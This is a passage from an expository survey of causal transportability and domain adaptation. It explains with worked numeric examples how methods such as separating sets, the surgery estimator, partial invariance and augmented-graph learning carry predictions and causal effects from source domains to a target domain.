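Several source domains together can be enough to determine a causal effect in the target domain even when no single one is. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Meta-Transportability of Causal Effects*, give an example in which a drug affects survival only through a biomarker. Hidden common causes link the drug to both the biomarker and survival. In source a, the biomarker responds to the drug as it does in the target domain, but survival depends on the biomarker differently. In source b, the reverse is true. A trial of the drug in either source alone gives the wrong answer for the target domain.

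The solution is to take one step from each source:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P_a(z | do(x)) · P_b(y | do(z))

The derivation starts by splitting the effect by the value of the biomarker z. Rule 2 replaces observing z with setting it, because the biomarker and survival have no hidden common cause of their own. Rule 3 then removes do(x) from the survival term, because the drug has no further effect on survival once the biomarker is set. Each of the two remaining terms is directly transportable from one source.

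Suppose the biomarker falls in 60% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients in source a. In source b, an experiment that sets the biomarker shows 90% survival when it is low and 50% when it is high. Survival in the target domain would then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 74% with the drug and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 58% without it. Averaging the results of two drug trials, as a conventional meta-analysis might, would not generally give this answer. Bareinboim and Pearl provide an algorithm that finds such combinations. In a larger example, the algorithm uses observations from the target domain as well as both trials.

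Experiments can also remove a difference between domains. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) considers a source in which the mechanism of one variable, C, differs from the target's. An experiment that sets C replaces that mechanism, so the rest of the source's behaviour can be used. A second source, with only observational data, supplies the mechanism of C. Combining the two sources gives the effect of another variable in the target domain, even if nobody can manipulate C there. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) uses several sources in a related way to help a learner choose good interventions in a new domain with less trial and error.

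The examples so far assume that one patient's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Vaccination is an exception, because it also protects the people a vaccinated person meets. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) extends selection diagrams to such cases with two domain nodes, one for differences in who the people are and one for differences in how they are connected. The effect estimated in a village vaccine trial might need adjusting for a city's denser contacts even if the residents were otherwise alike.

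### When domains record different variables

Selection diagrams require both domains to have the same variables, but real studies rarely record exactly the same ones. *Improving RCT-Based Treatment Effect Estimation Under Covariate Mismatch via Calibrated Alignment* (2026) considers a randomized trial and a large observational study that share only some variables. For instance, the trial might include a genetic test, while the observational study includes income. The paper aims to use the observational study to improve estimates of how the treatment effect varies within the trial's population, which is a narrower task than transporting the effect to another population.

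Studies may also describe the same system at different levels of detail. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026), in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*, map several detailed causal models into parts of one coarser model. In their example, a researcher wants to model how predators and hunting affect deer and squirrels. One existing model covers hunting, squirrels, deer and berry bushes. Another covers wolves, eagles, squirrels, red deer and fallow deer. Both models can be brought to the same level by combining the two deer species, grouping wolves and eagles as predators, and leaving out the berry bushes.

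For this to work, intervening in a detailed model and then simplifying the result must give the same answer as intervening in the coarse model. This can fail if wolves mostly hunt red deer, because the effect of more wolves on the total number of deer then depends on the mix of species, which the coarse model leaves out. Schooltink and Zennaro use their method to merge datasets, but matching the variables does not show that two forests have the same mechanisms.

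A mechanism can also stay the same while its inputs change. In a digit example from *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025), Y is X₁ − X₂ modulo 10 in the source domain and X₃ − X₂ modulo 10 in the target domain, apart from noise. No set of features has the same relation to Y in both domains. But a researcher who knows the inputs in each domain can learn subtraction from the source data and apply it to X₃ and X₂ without any target data. Learned mechanisms can also be chained, for example to compute a greatest common divisor from maximum, minimum and subtraction. The paper's main results cover predictions, not interventions, and assume no hidden common causes.

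## Choosing predictors that stay valid in a new domain

Selection diagrams also help with ordinary prediction, where nobody intervenes and the aim is to find P*(y | x). X again stands for features, and the target domain has no recorded outcomes. The researcher can either compute P*(y | x) from other measurements or look for features whose relation to the outcome is the same across domains.

### What to measure in the target domain

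Pearl and Bareinboim discuss this problem briefly near the end of their 2011 paper. Suppose a researcher has estimated a conditional distribution from a large observational study in one city and wants to estimate it for another. If the cities differ in only a few mechanisms, a much smaller study in the second city may be enough.

Their example has four variables. In medical terms, suppose that age affects smoking, smoking affects lung disease, and both age and disease affect coughing. The cities differ only in how smoking depends on age. The joint distribution in the second city is then

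P(age) · P*(smoking | age) · P(disease | smoking) · P(cough | age, disease)

Only the second factor is new, so a survey of age and smoking in the second city is enough to compute P*(disease | cough), even without any data on coughs or disease there. If smoking is hard to measure, the researcher can leave it out of the graph. The domain node then points at the disease, so the second study has to record age and disease instead. The researcher needs the graph even when nobody intervenes, because the two distributions alone do not show which mechanism differs.

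*From Statistical Transportability to Estimating the Effect of Stochastic Interventions* (Correa and Bareinboim, 2019) provides a general procedure, which Pearl and Bareinboim did not give. A conditional distribution P*(y | x) is statistically transportable if the graphs, the full source distribution and the target distribution of some chosen variables together determine it uniquely.

In their example, an internet company wants to predict purchases (Y) from the type of advertisement shown (X) in a new country. Age affects both. Suppose that half of the customers at home are young, that 80% of the young and 20% of the old see a video advertisement, and that 10% of the young and 30% of the old buy after seeing one. Then 14% of those who see the video buy. What the company has to measure abroad depends on what differs there:

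- If customers' ages differ, a census is enough. With 80% of customers old, the figure becomes 20%.
- If the strategy for choosing advertisements differs, the company needs the new strategy. If 20% of the young and 80% of the old see the video, the figure becomes 26%.
- If buying behaviour differs, the company has to observe purchases in the new country.

The company could also add age to the features. P(y | x, age) is invariant in the first two cases, so the home data would then be enough.

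Correa and Bareinboim's algorithm is sound and complete. Any formula it returns is correct, and if it fails, two models fit the graphs and the data but give different values of P*(y | x). This is the same worst-case standard as for causal effects, so the algorithm fails for target shift with unlabelled features, even though those features often determine the new P(Y). The graph domain → Y → X also allows models in which X has the same distribution in every class, where the features carry no information about P(Y). The solution for target shift excludes these models by assuming linear independence, a condition on the probabilities rather than the graph.

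### Separating sets

A simpler approach is to use only features whose relation to the outcome Y is the same in both domains. Let the domain node D be 0 in the source domain and 1 in the target domain. A set of features A is a separating set if it d-separates Y from D.

The proof that P(Y | A) is then invariant takes one step. By the Markov assumption, d-separation makes Y independent of D given A, so

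P(y | a) = P(y | a, D = 0) = P(y | a, D = 1) = P*(y | a)

for every value a that occurs in both domains. This is the test for S-admissibility without a treatment. Magliacane and colleagues point out that the result is not new, and that their contribution is a way to find separating sets when the graph is unknown.

They illustrate the idea with three measurements of blood cells in mice. X₁ causes Y, and Y causes X₃. The target domain consists of mice that have received a drug, which affects X₁ and X₃ but not Y directly. Two paths connect the domain node to Y:

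- D → X₁ → Y is a chain, which X₁ blocks.
- D → X₃ ← Y has a collider at X₃, so it is blocked unless the model uses X₃.

The only separating set is therefore {X₁}. Conditioning on X₃ opens the second path. Suppose, for example, that X₃ is close to Y in untreated mice and that the drug raises X₃ by 3. If X₃ is 5, then Y is about 5 in an untreated mouse but about 2 in a treated one. Among mice with X₃ = 5, Y and the domain are dependent, so the source relation between Y and X₃ is misleading in the target domain.

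A method that uses only source data would still select X₃ if X₃ predicts Y more precisely there. For example, let Y be X₁ plus noise with variance 1, and let X₃ be Y plus noise with variance 0.25. In untreated mice, X₁ has mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from both features is 0.2X₁ + 0.8X₃, with an average squared error of 0.2, while X₁ alone gives an error of 1. If the drug raises X₃ by 3, the error of the two-feature model increases to 5.96, while the error of the model using X₁ alone stays at 1, even if the drug also changes the distribution of X₁.

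### Transfer bias and incomplete-information bias

Magliacane and colleagues split the total bias of a prediction into two parts. Let Ŷ⁰ be the best prediction according to source data and Ŷ¹ the best according to target data, if anyone had the outcomes. For a model that uses the features A,

Ŷ¹(all features) − Ŷ⁰(A) = [Ŷ¹(A) − Ŷ⁰(A)] + [Ŷ¹(all features) − Ŷ¹(A)]

The first bracket is the transfer bias, which comes from using the source relation in the target domain. The second is the incomplete-information bias, which comes from leaving out features.

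For a treated mouse with X₁ = 2 and X₃ = 6, the best prediction corrects for the drug's effect on X₃ and is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.8. The model with only X₁ predicts 2, so it has no transfer bias but an incomplete-information bias of 0.8. The source model with both features predicts 5.2, so it has a transfer bias of −2.4 and no incomplete-information bias.

A separating set removes the transfer bias, but this isn't always worth the lost information. If the drug raises X₃ by c, the source model with both features has an error of 0.2 + 0.64c². When c is less than about 1.1, this is below 1, the error without X₃, so ignoring the change of domain gives better predictions than leaving out X₃.

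A separating set is useful because the researcher can estimate a limit on its error without target outcomes. The model's average squared error at each value of A is the same in both domains, but the overall average also depends on how common those values are. Suppose that age is the separating set, and that 40% of patients over 65 and 10% of younger patients are sick. The average squared error of the predicted probability is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 for the older group and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the younger. The overall average is therefore 0.12 in a hospital where 20% of patients are over 65, and 0.21 where 80% are. Magliacane and colleagues state that the overall average is the same in both domains with unlimited data, and mention changes in P(A) in a footnote as a problem for finite samples, but this difference remains with unlimited data. The hospital can correct for it by reweighting the source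 errors to match the ages of its own patients.

The corrected figure is also an upper limit on the error of the best possible target model, since that model could ignore the extra features. But it does not show how much better that model would be, because the incomplete-information bias depends on P*(Y | all features), which the researcher cannot observe.

### Direct causes, stable effects or all features

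If the domain node does not point at Y and there are no hidden common causes, the direct causes of Y form a separating set. A path that reaches Y through one of its causes is blocked, because that cause is in the set and is not a collider on the path. A path that leaves Y through an effect must contain a collider, because every arrow at the domain node points outward. The first collider after Y is a descendant of Y, so neither it nor any of its descendants can be a cause of Y, and the path is blocked.

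Larger separating sets may exist. Kostin and colleagues showed that the best one leaves out only the children of Y whose mechanisms changed and the descendants of those children. A researcher with unlabelled target data may also be able to re-estimate the changed mechanisms and use every feature.

To compare these choices, we can add a second effect, X₂, to the mouse example. X₂ is Y plus noise with variance 1, and the drug does not affect how X₂ depends on Y.

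| Model | Error in source domain | Error in target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause only (X₁) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Best separating set (X₁, X₂) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All features, source model | 0.17 | 4.17 |
| All features, mechanism of X₃ re-estimated | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The last model does not require any target outcomes if the researcher knows that the drug only adds a constant to X₃. Suppose X₁ averages 2 in treated mice. Y must then average 2 as well, so if X₃ averages 5, the drug adds 3. This calculation requires measurements of X₁ and X₃ from treated mice. It also assumes that P(Y | X₁) is unchanged, and any error in that assumption carries over into the new estimate.

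The usual argument for predicting from direct causes concerns worst-case error. In *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) take a set of features A and consider every target domain in which P(Y | A) is the same as in the source domains. They prove that predicting Y by its mean given A minimizes the largest squared error over these domains.

For any of these target domains, we can construct another permitted domain by keeping the joint distribution of A and Y and replacing all other features with noise unrelated to either. The model based on A has the same error in both domains. No other model can do better in the new one, because the other features no longer help predict Y. So no model can have a smaller worst-case error than the one based on A.

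If A contains only the direct causes of Y, this argument holds even if every effect of Y changes arbitrarily, but assuming that much change is often too pessimistic. In the billing example, predicting from age alone is right for 60% of patients over 65, and adding the test result raises this to 86% in both hospitals. If none of the features cause Y, as when predicting a disease from its symptoms, a model restricted to direct causes makes the same prediction for everyone.

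However, the theorem holds for any invariant set, including one that contains stable effects. Choosing between {X₁} and {X₁, X₂} therefore depends on which changes one wants to guard against. If the drug unexpectedly raised X₂ by 3 as well, the larger set's error would rise from 0.50 to 2.75, while the error of X₁ alone would stay at 1. Source data cannot determine this choice. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that any method without target outcomes needs some untestable assumption of this kind.

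They also give an example where the invariant model does better on average, not just in the worst case. The outcome affects one feature, and the strength of that effect varies randomly between domains. If the strengths average zero, a regression on all features, fitted to the pooled source data, has a larger expected error in a new domain than the invariant model, which leaves that feature out. If the average isn't zero, the pooled regression can have the smaller expected error unless the strengths vary enough.

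In *Causal Domain Adaptation*, Javidian (2026) instead predicts from the outcome's whole Markov blanket by default, assuming that the blanket's relation to the outcome is invariant. He suggests using only the direct causes if the effects are unstable.

### The surgery estimator

Sometimes no useful separating set exists, and the researcher has no target data for re-estimation. Suppose doctors inject a contrast agent before some scans (X₃), depending on the patient's disease (Y) and on hospital policy, which differs between hospitals. The scan result (X₄) depends on both the disease and the contrast agent. The arrows are Y → X₃, domain → X₃, Y → X₄ and X₃ → X₄.

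Here X₃ is a collider between the disease and the domain, and X₄ is an effect of X₃. Conditioning on either feature opens a path between the two, so only the empty set separates them. A model that uses no features would give every patient the same probability of disease.

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, propose removing the changed mechanism instead of the feature. In any hospital, the joint distribution is

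P(y) · P*(x₃ | y) · P(x₄ | y, x₃)

Only the middle factor differs between hospitals, and intervening on X₃ removes it. What remains gives

P(y | do(x₃), x₄) ∝ P(y) · P(x₄ | y, x₃)

Both factors are invariant, and the researcher can estimate them from source data. The formula is called the surgery estimator, after the removal of arrows from the graph. It uses the contrast agent to interpret the scan but does not use the doctor's decision as evidence about the disease. Nobody has to intervene, because x₃ in the formula is whatever the doctor chose.

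Suppose that 10% of patients are sick. With contrast, the scan is positive for 80% of the sick and 10% of the well. Without contrast, it is positive for 10% of each group, so it is useless. The surgery estimator gives a probability of being sick of 0.47 after a positive scan with contrast, 0.02 after a negative scan with contrast, and 0.10 after any scan without contrast.

Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that this approach covers strictly more cases than choosing features. Every prediction from a separating set is also a surgery prediction, but some surgery predictions don't come from any separating set. In their example, which involves lung cancer, chest pain and aspirin, unrecorded smoking affects both cancer and aspirin use, and hospitals differ in how they prescribe aspirin. The formula for this example has the same form.

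An invariant formula can still have a different error in each domain. If the source hospital gives contrast to 80% of the sick and 20% of the well, the true probability of disease after a positive scan with contrast is 0.78. The surgery estimate is 0.47, which would be correct only in a hospital where the decision to use contrast did not depend on the disease. The table compares the average squared error of three models under different policies.

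| Model | Source hospital | Half of all patients get contrast | Only well patients get contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, source model | 0.048 | 0.089 | 0.156 |
| Surgery estimator | 0.061 | 0.076 | 0.101 |
| No features | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The surgery estimator is better than the source model under both new policies. But under the last policy, which a hospital might adopt if the disease made contrast dangerous, it is worse than using no features. This is because patients with the disease never get an informative scan, and some healthy patients get false alarms.

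Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, prove that this can happen in this graph. They also show that using all the stable features gives the smallest worst-case error when Y has no direct arrow to any variable downstream of its changed children, apart from those children themselves. The arrow from the disease to the scan result violates this condition because the scan is downstream of the contrast agent. When the condition fails, Liu and colleagues estimate the worst-case error of each set of stable features by searching over possible new mechanisms for the changed variables, then choose the set with the smallest error.

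Subbaswamy and colleagues choose between candidate surgery estimators by their error on held-out source data. In the table, this would favour the estimator that uses the scan, with an error of 0.061, over the one that uses no features, with an error of 0.090. A hospital concerned only with the worst case would make the opposite choice. Subbaswamy and colleagues do prove worst-case optimality if the formula either reduces to an ordinary prediction from a separating set or does not depend on the changed variables.

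The surgery estimator can also handle a change in the mechanism of Y, even though no separating set works in that case. It then drops P(y) as well, leaving only P(x₄ | y, x₃). After a positive scan with contrast, the probability of disease becomes 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) = 0.89, as if half of all patients were sick. This number is the same in every hospital, but it is far too high in one where the disease is rare.

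### Combining and compressing features

The predictions so far use the features as recorded, but many models first convert them into a representation, such as a total score or the output of a neural network. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim (2024) call a representation transportable if the source distributions and the selection diagrams determine the average outcome in the target domain for each value of the representation.

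A representation can fail this test even when P(Y | X) is invariant. Suppose there are two yes-or-no symptoms, and the probability of disease is 0.9 for patients with only the first and 0.2 for patients with only the second. A model that only counts symptoms treats these patients alike. Among patients with one symptom, the probability of disease in the target domain can be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9, depending on what share of them have the first symptom. Conditioning on the count does not block the path from the domain through the symptoms to the disease.

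A weighted sum such as 0.3X₁ + 0.7X₂ avoids the problem because it takes a different value for each combination of symptoms, so it loses no information. To handle the general case, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim work out which features a representation determines exactly and which it only constrains. They add the constraint to the graph as a new variable and then apply an existing transport algorithm.

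Transportability also allows predictions that are not invariant across the source domains. Suppose that hospital A has the same disease rates by age as the target hospital, but a different test. Hospital B has the same test but different disease rates. If age does not affect the test directly, then

P*(y | age, test) ∝ P_A(y | age) · P_B(test | y)

If 40% of patients over 65 are sick in hospital A, and the test in hospital B has the error rates used earlier, the probability of disease after a positive test is again 0.84. This time, the calculation requires no data from the target hospital. A method that looks for features with the same relation to the disease in both source hospitals would have to discard both the test and age.

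Jalaldoust and Bareinboim use a more complex example of this kind to argue that causal features are not the only ones that generalize. In their example, one feature causes the outcome and has an invariant relation to it, but a transportable representation that also includes other features predicts the outcome better. This approach requires the researcher to know which mechanisms each source shares with the target domain.

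### Partial invariance when the outcome's mechanism changes

Unlabelled target data can replace some of this knowledge. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, study cases where the mechanism of Y itself changes. They split the prediction into two parts:

P*(y | x) = ρ_y(x, ψ*(x))

The function ρ_y is the same in every domain, so labelled source data are enough to estimate it. The function ψ* may change, but it does not involve the outcome, so unlabelled target data are enough.

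The earlier target-shift calculation within age groups has this form. There, ψ* is the share of positive tests at a given age, and ρ(w) = (w − 0.1) / 0.7 converts that share into a probability of disease. Among patients over 65, 52% of tests were positive, which gave a probability of 0.6.

Goddard and Xiang extend this calculation to more classes and to continuous features. They require effects of Y whose mechanisms have not changed. The set of features x must include the other direct causes of those effects and exclude all descendants of Y. For each chosen effect, the average given x in the target domain is the sum of the class averages weighted by P*(y | x). With L classes, L − 1 such effects are enough if the equations have a unique solution. When too few are available, the researcher can assume a form for P*(y | x), such as a logistic model.

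The method needs a separate effect for each equation partly because it uses only averages. An X-ray with three possible results could otherwise supply two equations by itself. However, the method does not require the whole distribution of each effect to be invariant, whereas sparse joint shift does.

The resulting classifier uses the test results to estimate how common the disease is at each age, but it doesn't use the individual patient's result. If the whole distribution of the test given disease and age is invariant, the hospital can use Bayes' rule to include that result. For a patient over 65 with a positive test, the probability of disease rises from 0.6 to 0.6 × 0.8 / 0.52 = 0.92.

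Goddard and Xiang also bound the error in the target domain. It is at most the error that the method estimates from its own predicted probabilities, plus the largest departure from exact partial invariance, plus terms for the errors in estimating ρ and ψ*. An error in ψ* adds more to the bound when the chosen effects barely distinguish the classes. More data can reduce the estimation errors, but measuring the departure from invariance would require target outcomes.

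## When the causal graph is not known

Most of the methods described so far need a causal graph, or at least enough of one to show which features separate the outcome from the domain node. Researchers can try to learn the graph from data, but data from one domain usually fit several graphs.

### What one domain leaves open

Suppose age affects a disease and the disease affects a test result, so the graph is age → disease → test. This chain implies that age and the test result are independent given the disease. The reversed chain, age ← disease ← test, and the fork, age ← disease → test, imply the same independence. All three graphs can generate the same distributions, so we could not distinguish them even with unlimited records. The collider, age → disease ← test, implies a different pattern of independence.

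Graphs that imply the same independences form a Markov equivalence class. They link the same pairs of variables and share every collider whose two causes are not linked to each other. Three variables can form 25 graphs without loops, which fall into 11 classes. Background knowledge can narrow the choice within a class. For example, no disease changes a patient's age, so only the first chain is possible here.

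Researchers have to assume faithfulness to find the right class, because influences that cancel out would lead them to wrongly remove a link. With finite data, they can make the same mistake if a statistical test misses a weak influence.

With a single feature X, the graphs X → Y and Y → X are equivalent, so we cannot tell from one hospital's records whether to expect P(Y | X) or P(X | Y) to carry over. In the first target-shift example, switching between these two assumptions changed the estimated frequency of disease from 19% to 40%.

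### What several source domains add

Labelled data from a second hospital can show whether the disease causes the test result or the reverse. Suppose the disease is more common there but the test's error rates are the same, so the test result is independent of the domain (the hospital) given the disease. No measured variable affects the domain, so arrows only leave the domain node. If the test result caused the disease, the disease would be a collider between the test result and the domain, and conditioning on it would make them dependent. The graph must therefore be domain → disease → test.

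This argument fails if the error rates differ too, because the domain then has a direct link to both variables. A researcher can instead check under which causal direction the mechanisms change independently. The table shows four source hospitals where the disease causes the test result and the false-alarm rate is always 10%.

| Hospital | Frequency of disease | Detection rate | Share of positive tests | Probability of disease after a positive test |
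|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 14% | 0.36 |
| B | 10% | 80% | 17% | 0.47 |
| C | 40% | 50% | 26% | 0.77 |
| D | 40% | 80% | 38% | 0.84 |

Every combination of frequency and detection rate occurs, so knowing one gives no information about the other. The last two columns, which describe the same hospitals as if the test caused the disease, rise together. This suggests that the disease causes the test result. The comparison needs many domains, because two hospitals would show only one change in each column.

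### Invariance across source domains

With several source domains, a researcher might skip the graph and look for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every source domain. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues assume that this relation will also be the same in the target domain, but Magliacane and colleagues point out that this assumption can fail in simple cases.

In the earlier mouse example, X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₃. Suppose the source mice received several doses of a treatment that affects only X₁, and the target mice received a different drug, which raises X₃ by 3. The best source model uses both features and has an error of 0.2 at every dose, so the relation between Y and the two features is invariant across all source domains. In the target domain, the same model has an error of 5.96. Testing more doses of the first treatment would not have revealed the problem, because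 no dose changes how X₃ depends on Y.

*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (2025) gives the general reason, which is that invariant distributions result from shared mechanisms, and the shared mechanisms are what justify generalizing. Data from the source domains can show that a relation holds under the changes that occurred among them, but whether it will hold under a new kind of change depends on which mechanism that change affects.

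In this example, unlabelled target data would help. Among mice with the same X₁, those given the drug have a higher X₃. If the drug does not act on Y directly, it must affect X₃ by some route that bypasses both X₁ and Y.

### Proving that a set of features separates

Magliacane and colleagues built a search on this kind of reasoning. It has three steps:

1. Train a model on the source data with every possible set of features, and rank the sets by their error.
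2. Starting with the most accurate set, use an automatic theorem prover to check whether it must separate Y from the domain node, given the independences in the data and a list of assumptions.
3. Use the first set that passes. If none does, make no prediction.

For each set, the theorem prover may prove that the set is separating, prove that it is not, or do neither. The prover does not have to find the whole graph, because a set can be separating in every graph that fits the data.

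The difficulty is that nobody can test directly whether Y is independent of the domain given some features, since Y is missing from every target record. The proof has to be indirect. Besides faithfulness, it relies on these assumptions:

- The measured variables do not cause the differences between domains, and share no hidden common cause with them. This is reasonable if an experimenter assigns the treatments.
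- Any independence that involves Y and holds in the source domains also holds in the target domains.
- The change from source to target does not act directly on Y.

The last assumption is strong, but Magliacane and colleagues argue that the task generally cannot be solved without something like it. They defend it for experiments that switch off single genes when Y is the activity of a different gene, because switching off a gene should directly affect only that gene's activity. Data can sometimes support the assumption too. If the domain acted directly on Y, the effects of Y would normally also differ between domains. A known effect of Y that is independent of the domain, given variables that Y does not influence, is therefore evidence that the domain does not act directly on Y.

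The mouse example shows how a proof works. Suppose that the source data contain three patterns:

- Y varies with the dose of the first treatment. Since no measured variable affects the dose, the dose must affect Y.
- Among mice with the same X₁, Y no longer varies with the dose. The whole effect therefore passes through X₁. X₁ and Y also have no hidden common cause, because conditioning on X₁ would then connect the dose to Y.
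- Among mice with the same Y, X₃ does not vary with the dose. X₃ therefore cannot cause Y, because Y would then be a collider between the dose and X₃.

The new drug can affect Y only through X₁, whichever of the two features it acts on. {X₁} is therefore a separating set, and the researcher has proved this without any outcome data from the target mice.

### Tests of the search

Magliacane and colleagues simulated 200 systems, each with three measured variables, up to two hidden ones, and two experimental treatments. For the 121 systems where the search produced an answer, they compared its predictions with those of a standard method that picks the features with the lowest source error. With 1,000 records per domain and large treatment effects, the search gave smaller errors. When the treatments had little effect, it did worse than the standard method because it discarded useful features to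 avoid a negligible transfer bias. It was also inaccurate with only 100 records per domain.

The real data came from 441 ordinary mice and 13 groups of about 10 mice, each group with a different gene switched off. Magliacane and colleagues drew 1,000 small datasets from these, each with three blood measurements and two of the genes. The search made no prediction for 170 of the datasets and performed about as well as the standard method on the rest.

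These samples are too small for reliable independence tests. With 10 altered mice and 441 ordinary ones, a test at the 5% level has only a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.63 standard deviations. The search treats undetected differences as evidence of independence, so it may count a set as proven to separate when it does not. This could be why it abstained less often on the mice (17%) than in the simulations (40%), even though the simulated data were much better.

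The search is also slow and could handle only about seven variables on a laptop. Seven variables can form more than 1.1 billion graphs without loops, before allowing for hidden common causes.

Javidian, Pandey and Jamshidi (2021), in *Scalable Causal Domain Adaptation*, reduce the work by searching only within the outcome's Markov blanket. They prove that, under similar assumptions, the best separating set always lies there. If the blanket has ten variables, there are only 1,024 sets to test, however many features the data contain. In their tests, the original search ran for 72 hours on 12 variables and then crashed. Their method handled a cancer dataset reduced from 400,000 variables to 100,000, and selected 80 features. Its accuracy was 96.3%, compared with 96.9% for Adaboost, an ordinary method that does not use causal information. With a different algorithm for finding the blanket, accuracy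 fell to 88.1%.

The faster method can miss the domain node when it belongs to the blanket, because the node's value never varies within the source data. Javidian and colleagues therefore suggest using some target records with known outcomes, or treating the search for the blanket as a missing-data problem.

### Learning an augmented graph

Zhang and colleagues learn an augmented graph, which only has to describe how the distributions change. They adapt a method for finding causes in data from changing environments, in three steps:

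1. Add a variable for the domain and start with a link between every pair of variables. Remove the link between any two variables that are independent given some set of others. If a variable keeps its link to the domain, its mechanism changes, so give it a parameter θ whose value can differ between domains.
2. Orient the remaining links. The arguments about colliders and independent changes settle some directions. If the changes in two variables are dependent whichever way the arrow points, merge the variables into one node.
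3. If several graphs still fit, choose any graph from the equivalence class.

The third step is harmless for predicting Y, because every graph in the class describes the same distributions, but it would be a mistake if the aim were to predict the effect of a treatment. Suppose that the joint distribution of age and disease is the same in all domains. Then P(age) · P(disease | age) and P(disease) · P(age | disease) both equal that distribution, so either arrow leads to the same prediction. Under selective sampling, the arrow that best describes the changes can even point from effect to cause.

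A descriptive graph is reliable only for the kinds of change present in the data it was learned from. If the next hospital has older patients, an arrow from age to disease implies that one factor of the joint distribution changes, while the reversed arrow implies that two change together. If X₃'s mechanism is the same in every source domain, a graph learned from those domains contains no θ for it, so this method would also fail on the mouse counterexample.

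### Inferring how the target domain differs

Once they have the graph, Zhang and colleagues treat the target domain's θ as unknown and infer it from the unlabelled target features:

P(y | all target features) = ∫ P(y | x, θ) · P(θ | all target features) dθ

The first factor is the prediction for a patient with features x if we knew θ. The second is the probability of each value of θ, given the features of all target patients. The integral averages the predictions over all possible values of θ.

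Suppose hospitals A to D are representative, so a new hospital has a disease frequency of 10% or 40% and a detection rate of 50% or 80%, with all four combinations equally likely. In the new hospital, 13 of the first 50 tests are positive. The probabilities that it resembles A, B, C and D are now 5%, 18%, 64% and 13%. Averaging the last column of the earlier table, weighted by these probabilities, gives a 0.70 probability of disease after a positive test. If 26% of many thousands of tests were positive, the hospital would almost certainly resemble C, and the probability of disease after a positive test would be 0.77.

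This works because each rate can take only two values. If the rates could take any value, the answer would depend on the prior no matter how many patients the hospital tested, as in the earlier example with two variances.

For more complex data, Zhang and colleagues represent each changing mechanism with a neural network that takes θ as an input. They train the networks to generate realistic records, which gives labelled artificial data for the target domain. An ordinary classifier can then learn from these data.

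The largest gains were in locating a device from Wi-Fi signal strength. The data came from one hallway in three periods, and the task was to choose among 19 locations. Zhang and colleagues used two periods as source domains and the third as the target.

| Target | Augmented graph | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|
| Wi-Fi, period 1 | 70.8% | 46.8% |
| Wi-Fi, period 2 | 84.5% | 48.7% |
| Wi-Fi, period 3 | 83.0% | 43.6% |
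| Handwritten digits | 96.6% | 97.9% |
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 89.9% | 68.7% |
| House numbers | 89.3% | 81.6% |

The graphs learned from different pairs of periods were almost identical, which suggests that the Wi-Fi system had a stable structure. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the graph and how much from the neural networks or the inference of θ. Learning and inference took about six hours with 69 variables.

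Zhang and colleagues assumed the graph in the digit experiments, so those results do not test the graph learning. Their method was outperformed only on plain handwritten digits, an easy target on which a network trained on the pooled source images already reached 94.9% accuracy.

Other results were less decisive. The method classified blood cells from new patients with 96.8% accuracy when it had three source patients, compared with 95.7% for a neural network trained on pooled data. In simulations, its average accuracy was 4 to 7 percentage points higher than that of the best competing method. But with only ten repetitions per setting, one of six comparisons with the two strongest competing methods was significant at the 5% level.

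### Choosing from a short list of structures

Instead of searching all graphs, Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, consider three. In one, the outcome causes the features. The other two include hidden common causes. Each structure calls for a different kind of invariance:

- the features have the same distribution in every domain, given the outcome;
- the outcome has the same distribution in every domain, given the features;
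- the features have the same distribution in every domain.

The method trains a neural network to transform the features so that they predict the outcome and satisfy one of these conditions. The idea is that only the right condition can be met without losing useful information. Training gives most weight to whichever condition is closest to being met.

In simulations, it chose the right structure in at least 89% of runs with 2,000 records and at least 95% with 5,000, whichever of the three had generated the data. On five benchmarks built from published medical and biological networks, it was right in 75% to 95% of runs.

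The evidence on images is weaker. In one test, the method had to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 when colour was a good clue in the source domains and a misleading one in the target. It reached 45.2% accuracy, compared with 27.2% for ordinary training, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Behnam and Wang also chose the strength of the invariance penalty by accuracy in the target domain, which requires labels there. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the chosen structure depended on which style they held out, and their tests rejected all three conditions as exact descriptions. The method still had the highest average accuracy, at 64.3% compared with 62.2% for ordinary training.

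### A few labelled examples instead of a graph

A few labelled target records can replace much of this indirect reasoning. Kostin and colleagues suggest keeping every graph that fits the source data and finding the best invariant set of features for each. Labelled target data can then help choose among these sets.

In *Adapting, Fast and Slow* (December 2025), Jalaldoust and Bareinboim extend this idea to mechanisms that keep their form but take different inputs. They call a prediction circuit-transportable if the source data, the graphs and a list of shared mechanisms determine it uniquely. The target predictor is then a circuit that chains mechanisms learned from the source data. If the graphs and the list are unknown, their algorithm builds a predictor for each possibility and keeps the one with the smallest error on held-out target examples.

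In the earlier subtraction example, which has three features, each candidate lists the features that cause Y in each domain, in the order they enter the calculation. There are 82 ways to pair a source list with a target list of the same length, and another 16 candidates use target data alone. A few examples can be enough to pick a good predictor from these 98 candidates. By contrast, learning noisy subtraction of two digits from target data alone requires estimating 900 probabilities, even if we already know which digits matter.

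The cost of not knowing the structure depends on the size of the circuit. With T variables in the target circuit and n labelled target examples, the extra error is at most of order

√(T³ log T / n)

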